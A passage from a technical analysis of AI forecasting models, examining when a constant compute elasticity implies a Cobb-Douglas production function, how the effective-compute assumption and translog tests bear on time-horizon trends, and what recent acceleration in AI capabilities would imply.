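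To estimate the current value of η, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Staff at Anthropic have since reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the product of the three elasticities 0.56, well short of 1.

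The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on staff's beliefs about their own productivity, and because faster engineers don't raise total research effort by the same factor when experiments also need compute. The latest models probably contributed more per point than the early ones, so averaging over 16 points understates their effect. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's November estimate that the gain per point must have risen recently. The gain from the newest models could therefore be above 15% per point even if the average for the whole period is 9%.

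A second way to estimate η uses spending. Suppose the AI contribution to research depends on inference compute multiplied by capability to a power q. If a company divides its budget efficiently, η equals q times the share of research spending that goes to inference. Cunningham and colleagues derive values of q between 0.15 and 0.3 from older work on the trade-off between training and inference. If q is 0.3, inference would have to take up about half of all research spending for η to reach the threshold, and if q is 0.15, η would fall slightly short even if inference took up the whole budget. There are no public figures for the actual share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

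*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates stronger feedback. It puts the returns to software research between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Returns above 1 mean that progress accelerates, and the paper gives this a probability of about 60%. The estimate of returns applies once AI has automated the research, so it is compatible with a product of 0.56 while humans still do much of the work.

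Forecasts also depend on whether the elasticity is constant. If capability responds less and less to better algorithms, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while capability does not. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this diminishing response but set it to about zero, because the index has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute.

### Effective compute in the AI Futures model

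The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows the elasticity of the time horizon to vary. It predicts when AI will be able to replace all of a leading company's programmers, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need, then simulates how quickly effective compute will grow. The simulation allows for slower growth in compute and for AI that speeds up research.

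Under a power law with an elasticity of 0.454, doubling the horizon always takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. The model's users can keep this assumption or make each successive doubling easier or harder. The group prefers doublings that get easier. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at a finite level of capability, which is impossible under a power law.

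A small change in the difficulty of successive doublings has a large effect. Under the power law, each doubling of the horizon takes a 4.6-fold increase in effective compute, or 2.2 doublings. Suppose instead that the first doubling of the horizon takes 2.2 doublings of effective compute and each later one takes 90% as many as the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 2.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 22 doublings of effective compute, whereas under the power law it would lengthen about 1,000-fold. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, 22 doublings take less than six years. The two curves would be hard to tell apart with today's data, since they are almost the same over the first doubling or two of the horizon.

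This sensitivity is one reason the group has come to rely less on the horizon. The group also objects that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced the current version of the model in August, with three ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. The other two methods use the horizon and AI companies' revenue.

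In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially over time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the inputs are personal judgements, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views.

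Constant elasticities also appear in the newer methods. AI Futures Project prefers uplift partly because uplift minus 1 seems closer than the horizon to an exponential function of log effective compute, which is a power law in effective compute. The model assumes that revenue follows a power law too. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each point multiplies revenue by a fixed factor. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. If a tenfold increase in effective compute also adds 15 points, as the elasticity of 6.5 implies, then the elasticity of revenue with respect to effective compute is about 1.

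## When a constant elasticity implies a Cobb-Douglas form

Whitfill and colleagues rely on the effective-compute assumption to derive a Cobb-Douglas function from a constant compute elasticity. Without it, the implications of a constant elasticity depend on whether the elasticity is constant under one training method or all of them, and on what else one assumes about A.

In this section, each value of A stands for a training method. All quantities are positive, and output is a smooth function of A and C. In the examples, C is a multiple of the compute used in a reference training run, so C = 100 means a hundred times that compute.

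### A constant elasticity under one method

Suppose a developer uses a single method, A₀, and the elasticity equals γ at every level of compute:

d log Y / d log C = γ

Integrating from the reference run to any other value of C gives

log Y(C) − log Y(1) = γ · log C

so Y = k · C^γ, where k is the output of the reference run.

Both k and γ are properties of the method A₀, and another method need not follow a power law at all. For example, take

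Y = C^0.4 + (A − 1) · C^0.1

When A is 1, the second term is zero and the elasticity is exactly 0.4. When A is 2, the elasticity is 0.25 at C = 1 and 0.34 at C = 100. A researcher whose models all used the first method (A = 1) would find a constant elasticity and couldn't tell from those models that it varies with compute when A is 2.

Scaling laws are results of this limited kind. They are power laws that researchers fit to models of one type trained with different amounts of compute. Douglas and Verstyuk report exponents of about 0.05 to 0.15 for a wide range of models and say the value depends on the task, the model and even the dataset.

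### A constant elasticity under every method

Now suppose that every method gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, but that the slope may depend on the method:

∂log Y / ∂log C = γ(A)

The integration treats A as fixed, so the constant of integration can differ between methods and is itself a function of A. The result is

log Y = log g(A) + γ(A) · log C, or Y = g(A) · C^γ(A)

This is not a Cobb-Douglas function, because the exponent on compute changes with A.

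Suppose g(A) = 1 and γ(A) = 0.3 + 0.1 · log₂ A. The method with A = 1 then has an exponent of 0.3, and the method with A = 4 has an exponent of 0.5. They give equal output in the reference run, where C = 1. At C = 100 the outputs are about 4 and 10, and at C = 0.01 they are about 0.25 and 0.1. The method with A = 4 is therefore better for runs larger than the reference run but worse for smaller ones.

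The compute saving also depends on scale. A developer using the A = 1 method needs 2.5 times as much compute to match a run of the A = 4 method at C = 4, and 21.5 times as much to match one at C = 100.

In this example, the elasticity of output with respect to A is 0.1 · log₂ C. It triples from 0.2 to 0.6 as C rises from 4 to 64, even though each method's compute elasticity is constant. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the compute elasticity as a stand-in for the elasticity with respect to A, acknowledge this possibility. If new algorithms help more at larger scale, as some experiments suggest, a constant elasticity in compute doesn't guarantee a constant elasticity in algorithmic efficiency.

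### The same elasticity under every method

If γ is also the same number for every method, the integration gives

Y = g(A) · C^γ

Output is now separable, meaning it is a function of A, g(A), multiplied by a function of C, so switching methods multiplies output by the same factor at every level of compute. The function is Cobb-Douglas in compute, but g can be any positive function of A.

For instance, suppose γ is 0.4 and g(A) = 2A/(1 + A), which never exceeds 2. Each doubling of compute multiplies output by 1.32. Doubling A from 1 to 2 multiplies output by 1.33, but doubling it from 4 to 8 multiplies output by only 1.11. The elasticity of output with respect to A falls from 0.5 at A = 1 to 0.11 at A = 8.

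Vîlcu and Vîlcu (2014), in *Some characterizations of the quasi-sum production models*, prove a version of this result for any number of inputs. If the elasticity with respect to one input is constant, output is a power of that input times a function of the others. They consider only quasi-sum functions, which transform each input separately, add the results and transform the total. The integration above doesn't need that restriction. If data is a separate input, g becomes a function of both A and data.

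### Relabelling algorithmic efficiency

The freedom of g matters less than it seems if A is an index with no unit of its own. In the example with a ceiling, the labels 1, 2, 4 and 8 only put the methods in order. One can replace A with a new label, A* = g(A)^(1/γ), as long as g is increasing. Then g(A) = (A*)^γ, and the production function becomes

Y = (A* · C)^γ

With γ at 0.4, the new label is g(A) to the power 2.5.

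| Old label, A | Output relative to the A = 1 method, g(A) | New label, A* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 4.21 |

The new labels measure how efficiently each method uses compute. A developer using the last method needs 1/4.21 as much compute as a developer using the first to reach any given output. This matches Cunningham and colleagues' definition of algorithmic efficiency. With that definition, separability and a constant elasticity imply a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents. The ceiling now limits the index, since no method can have an A* above 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

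Defining A* as g(A)^(1/δ), for any positive δ, gives Y = (A*)^δ · C^γ. The exponent on A* is therefore a choice of scale, since the index has no unit. The substantive claim is that output is separable in A and C, and relabelling the methods can't make it separable if it isn't. When two methods have different exponents on compute, the ratio of their outputs changes with C, whatever numbers one assigns to the methods.

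A researcher who relabels A also has to change the law for ideas. If A* = A², for example, the new index grows twice as fast, its exponent in the production function, δ, is halved, and so is β. The contribution of algorithms to steady output growth, δ · (λ/β) · g_E, stays the same because δ/β doesn't change. A relabelling that isn't a power, such as the one in the table, would also change the form of the law.

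### Adding effective compute

In their Proposition 2, Whitfill and colleagues prove that if Y = F(AC), the compute elasticity is constant if and only if

log Y = α + γ · log A + γ · log C

Write X for effective compute, AC. As in the growth equation, the compute elasticity equals d log F / d log X. If this slope is γ for every X, integrating gives log F = α + γ · log X, which is the equation above. In the other direction, differentiating the equation with A fixed gives γ. In the original units,

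Y = k · (AC)^γ

where k = e^α. If γ is 0.454, doubling both inputs multiplies output by 1.88.

The effective-compute assumption makes evidence from a single method much more informative. F has only one argument, so a developer who varies C under one method traces out F. This rules out the earlier examples, in which another method has a different exponent or no constant exponent, wherever the two methods cover the same range of effective compute.

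The power law determines output only within the measured range of effective compute, A × C. Suppose models with A = 1 follow a power law from C = 1 to C = 10,000. For a method with A = 10, this determines output only between C = 0.1 and C = 1,000. A run with the better method at C = 10,000 has an effective compute of 100,000, ten times the largest value measured. This problem usually affects forecasts of new models, because developers improve their algorithms and increase their compute at the same time.

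Whitfill and colleagues tested the proposition by fitting one slope to the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their regression gives each combination of model family and benchmark its own constant, which absorbs any difference in level between the two training methods. A good fit therefore supports the separable form g(A) · C^γ, but the fit would be equally good for any g. They concede in a footnote that the data can't distinguish their model from others with a constant elasticity. This matters if A is measured independently, but hardly matters if A is only an index, because relabelling A then turns the separable form into the effective-compute form.

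### Unit substitution for any F

The elasticity of substitution between A and C is 1 under Y = F(AC), even if F is not a power law. The extra output from one more unit of C is A · F′(AC), and the extra output from one more unit of A is C · F′(AC). When one divides the first by the second, F′ cancels:

M = A/C

As in the Cobb-Douglas case, this makes σ equal to 1.

*Geometry of quasi-sum production functions with constant elasticity of substitution property* (Chen, 2013) contains the same result as part of a classification of all quasi-sum functions with constant σ. The class with σ = 1 includes any increasing function of a Cobb-Douglas product, which Chen calls a *homothetic* Cobb-Douglas function. So effective compute alone implies a Cobb-Douglas form in this looser sense.

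Each curve of equal output consists of all the combinations of A and C with the same product, whatever F is. F only determines how much output each curve represents. A constant compute elasticity is therefore an extra claim about the scale of output, and it can fail if a researcher measures the same capability on a different scale.

Suppose F(X) = X/(1 + X), which could describe a test score with a maximum of 1. The compute elasticity is 1/(1 + X), so it falls from 0.5 at X = 1 to 0.01 at X = 99. At both points, a developer could halve compute and double algorithmic efficiency without changing the score.

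Conversely, a constant compute elasticity doesn't imply that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. In the earlier example where g has a ceiling, the compute elasticity is 0.4 everywhere, but σ is 0.82 at A = 1 and 0.59 at A = 8, because algorithms become a poorer substitute for compute as g approaches its ceiling. These values of σ depend on the original labels for A, and σ would be 1 with the labels A*. Estimates of σ for an input without a natural unit therefore need a stated scale for that input.

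If output Y depends on A and C only through effective compute, AC, then its elasticities with respect to A and C are equal. The converse also holds. If the two elasticities are equal at every combination of A and C, log Y can depend only on log A + log C, which is log AC. Vîlcu and Vîlcu prove the equivalent result for quasi-sum functions with any number of inputs.

### A constant elasticity in algorithms too

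To get a Cobb-Douglas function with unequal exponents, start from Y = g(A) · C^γ and assume that output also has a constant elasticity δ with respect to A:

d log g / d log A = δ

Integrating gives g(A) = k · A^δ, and therefore

Y = k · A^δ · C^γ

With δ at 0.6 and γ at 0.4, doubling A multiplies output by 1.52 and doubling C multiplies it by 1.32. Because output is separable, showing that δ is constant at one level of compute is enough.

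This assumption is more than a definition only if A is measured independently of Y. Suppose A measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given training loss, while Y is the time horizon. By the GPT-2 measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If δ and γ are both 0.454, that progress would lengthen the horizon 20-fold at fixed compute. But some advances might help a model finish long tasks more than they lower its loss. If δ were 0.6, the horizon would lengthen 51-fold. In this case, δ can't be inferred from the compute elasticity, even if that elasticity is constant and its value is known.

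It isn't enough for each elasticity to be constant as its own input changes. Consider

log Y = 0.4 · log A + 0.4 · log C + 0.05 · log A · log C

For any fixed A, log Y is linear in log C, and for any fixed C it is linear in log A. But the compute elasticity is 0.4 when A is 1 and 0.515 when A is 10, so the function is not Cobb-Douglas. If log Y is linear in log C for every A, it has the form log g(A) + γ(A) · log C. For this to be linear in log A at every level of C, both log g and γ must be linear in log A. The function can therefore differ from Cobb-Douglas only by a multiple of log A · log C.

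### Adding constant returns to scale

Under constant returns to scale, multiplying both inputs by any factor multiplies output by the same factor:

f(tA, tC) = t · f(A, C)

Differentiating with respect to t, setting t to 1 and dividing by Y shows that the two output elasticities sum to 1, a result known as Euler's theorem. If the compute elasticity is γ everywhere, the elasticity with respect to A is 1 − γ everywhere. Integrating as before gives

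Y = k · A^(1−γ) · C^γ

For example, a compute elasticity of 0.4 would imply an elasticity of 0.6 with respect to A, without any data on algorithms.

Economists often derive the Cobb-Douglas function in this way, usually for labour and capital. Vale (2024), in *A note on the Cobb-Douglas function*, assumes a firm has constant returns and produces each level of output at the lowest cost. If labour's share of that cost is the same at all wages, rental prices and output levels, the production function must be Cobb-Douglas. The constant cost share fixes the ratio of the two output elasticities, and constant returns fix their sum. Both elasticities are therefore constant, and integrating them gives the Cobb-Douglas form.

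Douglas and Verstyuk's elasticity of 0.20 for computing hardware also assumes constant returns, because they calculate it by subtracting labour's share of value added from 1. They point out that 0.20 would be an upper bound if there were other inputs, such as energy.

Constant returns are harder to justify for A and C. The usual argument for constant returns is that a second identical factory, with its own workers and machines, doubles production. A second identical training run only produces another copy of the same model, which adds nothing to capability as measured by the time horizon or a benchmark. A company can also use the same algorithm in both runs without acquiring it twice, unlike a machine.

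The assumption is also very restrictive in combination with effective compute. Equal exponents that sum to 1 must both be 0.5, so the production function would have to be

Y = k · √(AC)

Constant returns to scale make F a square root, even without assuming a constant elasticity, because scaling A and C by any factor k multiplies AC by k² and must multiply output by k. The function with an elasticity of 0.454 has slightly decreasing returns. The textbook chapter *Contemporary Production Theory* explains that returns to scale are the sum of the individual output elasticities, which is 0.908 here, so doubling both inputs multiplies output by 1.88 instead of 2.

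The figure of 0.908 depends on measuring A by the compute it saves. If we instead use A* = A^0.83, the same function becomes k · (A*)^0.546 · C^0.454, which has constant returns. Rescaling A doesn't change the models, so we learn little about AI from returns to scale unless A has a meaningful unit.

Cunningham and colleagues use a similar freedom when they assume that research effort, R, has constant returns to researchers and compute. They call this "without loss of generality" because R is a latent index, and another elasticity in their model absorbs any change in its scale. But rescaling R can produce constant returns only if R is homothetic, meaning that it is an increasing function of a function with constant returns. If R is not homothetic, the assumption restricts how researchers and compute combine.

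### Why a short range proves little

Every smooth production function looks like a Cobb-Douglas function if one examines a small enough part of it. Choose units so that A and C are both 1 at some starting point, and let δ and γ be the elasticities there. A first-order Taylor approximation of log Y is

log Y ≈ log k + δ · log A + γ · log C

which is the Cobb-Douglas form in logarithms. A good fit over a narrow range is therefore unavoidable.

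Suppose output is actually Y = 1 + 0.5 · log C. The elasticity at C = 1 is 0.5, so the local power law is C^0.5. This power law overestimates output by 0.4% at C = 1.2, by 5% at C = 2, and by a factor of three at C = 100.

Economists look for such departures by adding the second-order terms:

log Y ≈ log k + δ · log A + γ · log C + ½ · b_AA · (log A)² + ½ · b_CC · (log C)² + b_AC · log A · log C

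This is the translog function, which Christensen, Jorgenson and Lau introduced in the early 1970s. Differentiating it with respect to log C gives the compute elasticity:

∂log Y / ∂log C = γ + b_CC · log C + b_AC · log A

The elasticity changes with compute under a fixed method if b_CC isn't zero, and it differs between methods at the same level of compute if b_AC isn't zero. Each set of assumptions above restricts the coefficients differently.

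| Assumption | Production function | Translog coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Constant compute elasticity under each method | g(A) · C^γ(A) | b_CC = 0 |
| Same constant compute elasticity under all methods | g(A) · C^γ | b_CC = b_AC = 0 |
| Effective compute only | F(AC) | δ = γ and b_AA = b_CC = b_AC |
| Effective compute, constant elasticity | k · (AC)^γ | δ = γ and all three b's = 0 |
| Constant elasticities for both inputs | k · A^δ · C^γ | all three b's = 0 |
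| Constant compute elasticity, constant returns | k · A^(1−γ) · C^γ | δ = 1 − γ and all three b's = 0 |

If A is an index without a unit, relabelling its values can make b_AA zero, so only the other two second-order terms provide an empirical test.

### Running the translog test

Estimating b_CC takes at least three models trained with the same method. If two successive tenfold increases in compute lengthen the horizon from 10 minutes to 28 and then to 81, the elasticity is steady at about 0.45. If the third model reaches only 60 minutes, the average elasticity falls to about 0.33 over the second increase, and b_CC is negative.

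A test of whether b_AC is zero needs at least four models, two from each of two methods, at the same two levels of compute. Suppose ten times the compute lengthens the horizon from 10 minutes to 28 under the old method. If the horizon under the new method goes from 20 to 57 minutes, the proportional gains are equal and b_AC is zero. If it goes from 20 to 80, the new method's elasticity is higher, at 0.60, so the effects of method and compute are not separable. The researcher doesn't need to measure A, because assigning any two different values to the methods would lead to the same conclusion.

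Measurement error can hide curvature, especially over a short range of compute. Suppose b_CC is −0.02. Over a tenfold range of compute, the curve is never more than 1.3% above a straight line through its ends. The gap increases with the square of the range on the logarithmic scale, so it reaches 24% over a 10,000-fold range. Even that could be mistaken for noise in a few horizon estimates. Yet if the average elasticity over those four orders of magnitude is 0.454, the elasticity falls from 0.55 to 0.36. Over the next four orders of magnitude, a power law would predict a 65-fold increase in the horizon, whereas the curved relation would give a 12-fold increase.

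Whitfill and colleagues' data also cover about four orders of magnitude, and they checked for curvature by replacing log C with (C^ρ − 1)/ρ. This expression approaches log C as ρ approaches zero, and a negative ρ means that the elasticity declines with compute. Their estimate of ρ was negative, and the share of variation explained, beyond the separate constants, rose from 0.949 to 0.972. They treat this as weak evidence of a falling elasticity, which is reasonable because the data cover only two families and the new form has an extra parameter to fit.

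The curved version is inconsistent with effective compute. Its elasticity is proportional to C^ρ and is the same for every method at a given level of compute, so b_CC is negative while b_AC is zero. Under Y = F(AC), b_CC and b_AC would have to be equal, and the elasticity would be proportional to (AC)^ρ. The elasticity would therefore fall as algorithms improved, even if compute stopped growing. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year and training compute fourfold, the choice between the two forms would make a considerable difference to a forecast.

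The translog function is itself a local approximation. In the earlier CES example, with σ and the weight both at 0.5, the compute elasticity starts at 0.5 and b_CC is −0.25. With 50% more compute, the translog formula gives an elasticity of 0.40, correct to two decimal places. With nine times the compute, it gives −0.05, which would mean that extra compute makes the model worse, but the true value is 0.1. The test can also miss curvature when log Y is an S-shaped function of log C, because b_CC is zero where the curve is steepest.

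Finally, the test works only if A and C vary separately. If developers always improve algorithms and increase compute together, log A and log C rise in step, and a regression can't separate the second-order terms.

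## Whether steady growth shows that the elasticity is constant

Time horizons and compute for research and development both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In Lemma 1 of their paper, Whitfill and colleagues infer from these trends that the compute elasticity stayed constant.

### The premises of Lemma 1

The argument has five premises:

- The time horizon, Y, grew at a constant rate.
- Total research and development compute, E + C, grew at a constant rate.
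- Experimental compute, E, and training compute, C, kept the same proportions.
- Algorithmic growth was at its steady state, g_A = (λ/β) · g_E.
- Output depends on algorithms and training compute only through their product, so Y = F(AC).

The proof is short. By the growth equation, the elasticity is the growth of output divided by the growth of effective compute:

∂log Y/∂log C = g_Y / (g_C + g_A) = g_Y / (g_C · (1 + λ/β))

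Steady horizon growth makes the numerator constant. Steady compute growth, fixed proportions and the steady state together make the denominator constant. The value of λ/β doesn't matter as long as it is constant.

There is little data for the denominator. To reconstruct OpenAI's compute from its spending, Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips the company used, how heavily it used them and what it paid. Josh You's estimate of the split between training and experiments covers only 2024. Nobody observes g_A directly, so its constancy is inferred from the law for ideas. Under that law, any gap between g_A and its steady state halves every ln 2 / (λ · g_E) years. That is six months if compute quadruples every year and λ is 1, but two years if λ is 0.25.

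Growth rates give a rough check on the size of the elasticity. On logarithmic axes, OpenAI's compute and its time horizons rose along lines with nearly the same slope, so γ · (1 + λ/β) is about 1. With λ/β at 0.95, γ is 0.51, not far from the 0.454 measured within model families. The check covers only the average elasticity over the period, so it can't show whether the elasticity stayed constant.

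### From one path to a whole curve

The premise that Y = F(AC) makes the elasticities with respect to A and C equal, which is why a single factor multiplies both growth rates in the growth equation. The premise also extends the result to models that nobody has trained.

Leading developers improved their algorithms and increased their compute together, so we have observed only one path through the possible combinations of A and C. A constant elasticity along that path doesn't by itself show how well a model trained with 2022's algorithms and 2025's compute would have performed. If performance depends only on the product of A and C, that model would perform like any other with the same effective compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, it would have 64 times the effective compute of a 2022 model. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, the best models would have reached that level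 by about mid-2023.

The historical path passes through every value of AC between its start and its end. If the elasticity was constant along the path, F must be a power law over that whole range. At 14-fold growth a year for six years, the range spans a factor of about 7.5 million.

### A CES function with the same history

Suppose instead that output follows the CES function from the earlier examples, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so that r = −1. It simplifies to

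Y = 2AC / (A + C)

and its compute elasticity is

A / (A + C) = 1 / (1 + C/A)

The elasticity depends only on the ratio of compute to algorithmic efficiency. If both inputs start at 1 and grow fourfold every year, the ratio stays at 1, the elasticity stays at 0.5, and output also grows fourfold a year. The Cobb-Douglas function √(AC) gives the same output in every year. If λ/β = 1, this history satisfies every premise of Lemma 1 except Y = F(AC), and the formula in the proof gives the correct elasticity at every date.

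The two functions differ as soon as the inputs stop moving together.

| Change from A = C = 1 | Output under √(AC) | Output under the CES function |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs × 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compute alone × 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| Compute alone × 100 | 10 | 1.98 |

After the tenfold increase in compute alone, the CES elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.09. Under the CES function, no amount of extra compute could double output without better algorithms. Cobb-Douglas also gives the wrong output when algorithms improve faster than compute grows. If algorithms kept improving fourfold each year but training compute only doubled each year, output after five years would be 62 times its starting level under the CES function and 181 times under Cobb-Douglas.

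The main forecast of Whitfill and colleagues would still hold, because it concerns a slowdown in all research and development compute. In the CES example, halving the growth of both training and experimental compute eventually halves the growth of algorithms too. The ratio C/A then stabilizes again, and output growth halves, as they predict. But using the same γ to predict the effect of one larger training run could give the wrong answer.

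The growth rates don't have to match exactly for the trend to look steady. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms 3.5-fold, with both again starting from 1. Over six years the CES elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.31, but output growth falls only from 3.74-fold to 3.65-fold a year. That change is too small to detect in time-horizon data. So without the effective-compute premise, a steady trend doesn't show that the elasticity was constant even in the past.

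### Substitution and biased technical change

Economists had the same difficulty with labour and capital. In 1971 Franklin Fisher published simulations of economies whose firms' technologies did not add up to a Cobb-Douglas function for the whole economy. A Cobb-Douglas function still fitted the simulated output well when labour's share of income happened to stay roughly constant.

The fit of Douglas and Verstyuk's model of AI research is also weak evidence for a constant elasticity, because computing hardware and research output both rose for decades and many other functions could reproduce a shared upward trend. With exponents of 0.2 for hardware and 0.8 for researchers, the model accounts for 66% to 93% of the variation in six measures of output. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from payroll data and did not tune them to the output series, which makes the match more impressive.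 But they acknowledge that research productivity may have grown exponentially, in which case a smaller exponent on hardware could fit as well.

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that time series on output, inputs and marginal products cannot identify the elasticity of substitution, as Oberfield and Raval summarise the result. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. Technical change is biased if it raises one input's marginal product by a larger proportion than another's.

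Let M be the marginal product of capital (K) divided by that of labour (L). For a CES function,

change in log M = −(1/σ) · change in log(K/L) + bias

Suppose capital per worker doubles and M halves. An elasticity of substitution of 1 with no bias explains this, but so does an elasticity of 0.5 if new technology alone would have doubled M over the same period. More observations don't by themselves distinguish the two explanations, because each adds one equation and one unknown bias.

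Oberfield and Raval conclude that estimation requires changes in input prices that are independent of the bias. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* reports more optimistic findings. It uses simulated data, whose true values are known, to find conditions under which researchers can estimate both substitution and bias reliably. The best results come from estimating the production function jointly with the first-order conditions, which link each input's price to its marginal product.

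That remedy is hard to apply to A and C. Algorithmic efficiency has no market price, so forecasters see only output and compute. In the CES example, the compute elasticity under any single method falls as training runs grow, but better algorithms keep raising it back to 0.5. Diminishing returns combined with biased progress therefore produce the same history as a power law. Comparing models within one family provides evidence to resolve this ambiguity, which the effective-compute premise assumes away.

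### The horizon trend since 2023

Steady horizon growth was a reasonable premise in March 2025, when METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Later estimates suggest that growth has accelerated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and still gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. But the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the estimated speed depends on the choice of tasks, but growth is faster in recent years on both sets. The early part of the long trend is also based on only three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

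Epoch AI ran a more formal test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted later models. For the logarithm of the time horizon, the ECI and a mathematics index, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact shape is uncertain. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration.

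Part of the acceleration may come from the way METR measures capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so a model can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes. But growth stayed fast afterwards, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 320 minutes about nine months later, a doubling time of roughly 113 days.

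Errors in the human completion times probably matter less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the time estimates. The horizons changed considerably, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

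The trend through late 2026 is harder to establish because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### The growth of compute

Training compute shows no comparable acceleration. In *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Epoch AI estimates a similar long-run rate for AI models in general. These figures cover only training compute, but Lemma 1 also requires steady growth in experimental compute.

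The supply of chips is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the supply for a while if developers take a larger share of chips, use them more efficiently or train for longer. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep gaining share in 2026, but once they hold much of the total, their growth will depend on how quickly the industry can make more chips.

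If growth in all research and development compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold and the elasticity stayed constant, horizon growth would eventually fall to 57% of its former rate. A doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to 230 days. A much sharper slowdown would be evidence that the elasticity had fallen. But a slowdown of the predicted size would not confirm the effective-compute premise, because the CES function above implies the same proportional response.

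### What an acceleration would imply

If the horizon starts growing faster while training compute grows steadily, either algorithms are improving faster or the elasticity has risen. The table shows how large each change would have to be on its own, assuming fivefold growth in compute throughout.

| Period | Horizon doubling time | Horizon growth, per year | Algorithmic progress needed if the elasticity is 0.454 | Elasticity needed if algorithms improve 3.4× a year |
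|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6× | 3.4× | 0.454 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 14× | 0.68 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 105× | 1.0 |

The last row probably exaggerates the lasting change. A trend that starts in 2024 counts the one-off jump from reasoning models as continuing growth. Reinforcement learning may also have had a temporary effect. It used a small share of training compute at first, so developers could scale it up much faster than the total, but only until that share became large. Greater use of inference compute also counts as algorithmic progress in this calculation, because C excludes it.

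If the elasticity did rise, the consequences depend on why. If Y = F(AC) holds, the elasticity of F rises with effective compute, so F is not a power law. The horizon would then accelerate even if both inputs grew steadily, as the AI Futures Project expects. Alternatively, reasoning models may respond more strongly to compute than earlier models with the same effective compute, in which case Y = F(AC) is false. Epoch AI's two lines fit the second explanation, but they plot capability against time, so faster algorithmic progress could also explain them.

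AI's own contribution to research could also explain an acceleration, and it would undermine the steady-state premise. It is unlikely to explain the acceleration in 2024, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. It is a more plausible explanation for late 2026, given the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic that Lifland and colleagues discuss. If algorithms improved faster than their steady-state rate, the formula in Lemma 1 would overstate the elasticity. At twice that rate, for example, the formula would give 0.68 when the true elasticity was 0.454.

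## How the measure of output changes the elasticity

Two researchers who agree about the same models can still report different compute elasticities if they measure output differently. For example, one may find a constant elasticity using the time horizon, while the other finds a falling one using the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

### The transformation rule

Let Y be one measure of capability and Z = h(Y) another, where h is smooth and increasing and both measures are positive. With algorithms fixed, the chain rule gives

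∂log Z/∂log C = [d log h(Y) / d log Y] · ∂log Y/∂log C

A small change in log h(Y) is h′(Y)/h(Y) times the change in Y, and a small change in log Y is 1/Y times the change in Y. The factor in brackets is therefore Y · h′(Y)/h(Y), and

elasticity of Z = [Y · h′(Y) / h(Y)] · (elasticity of Y)

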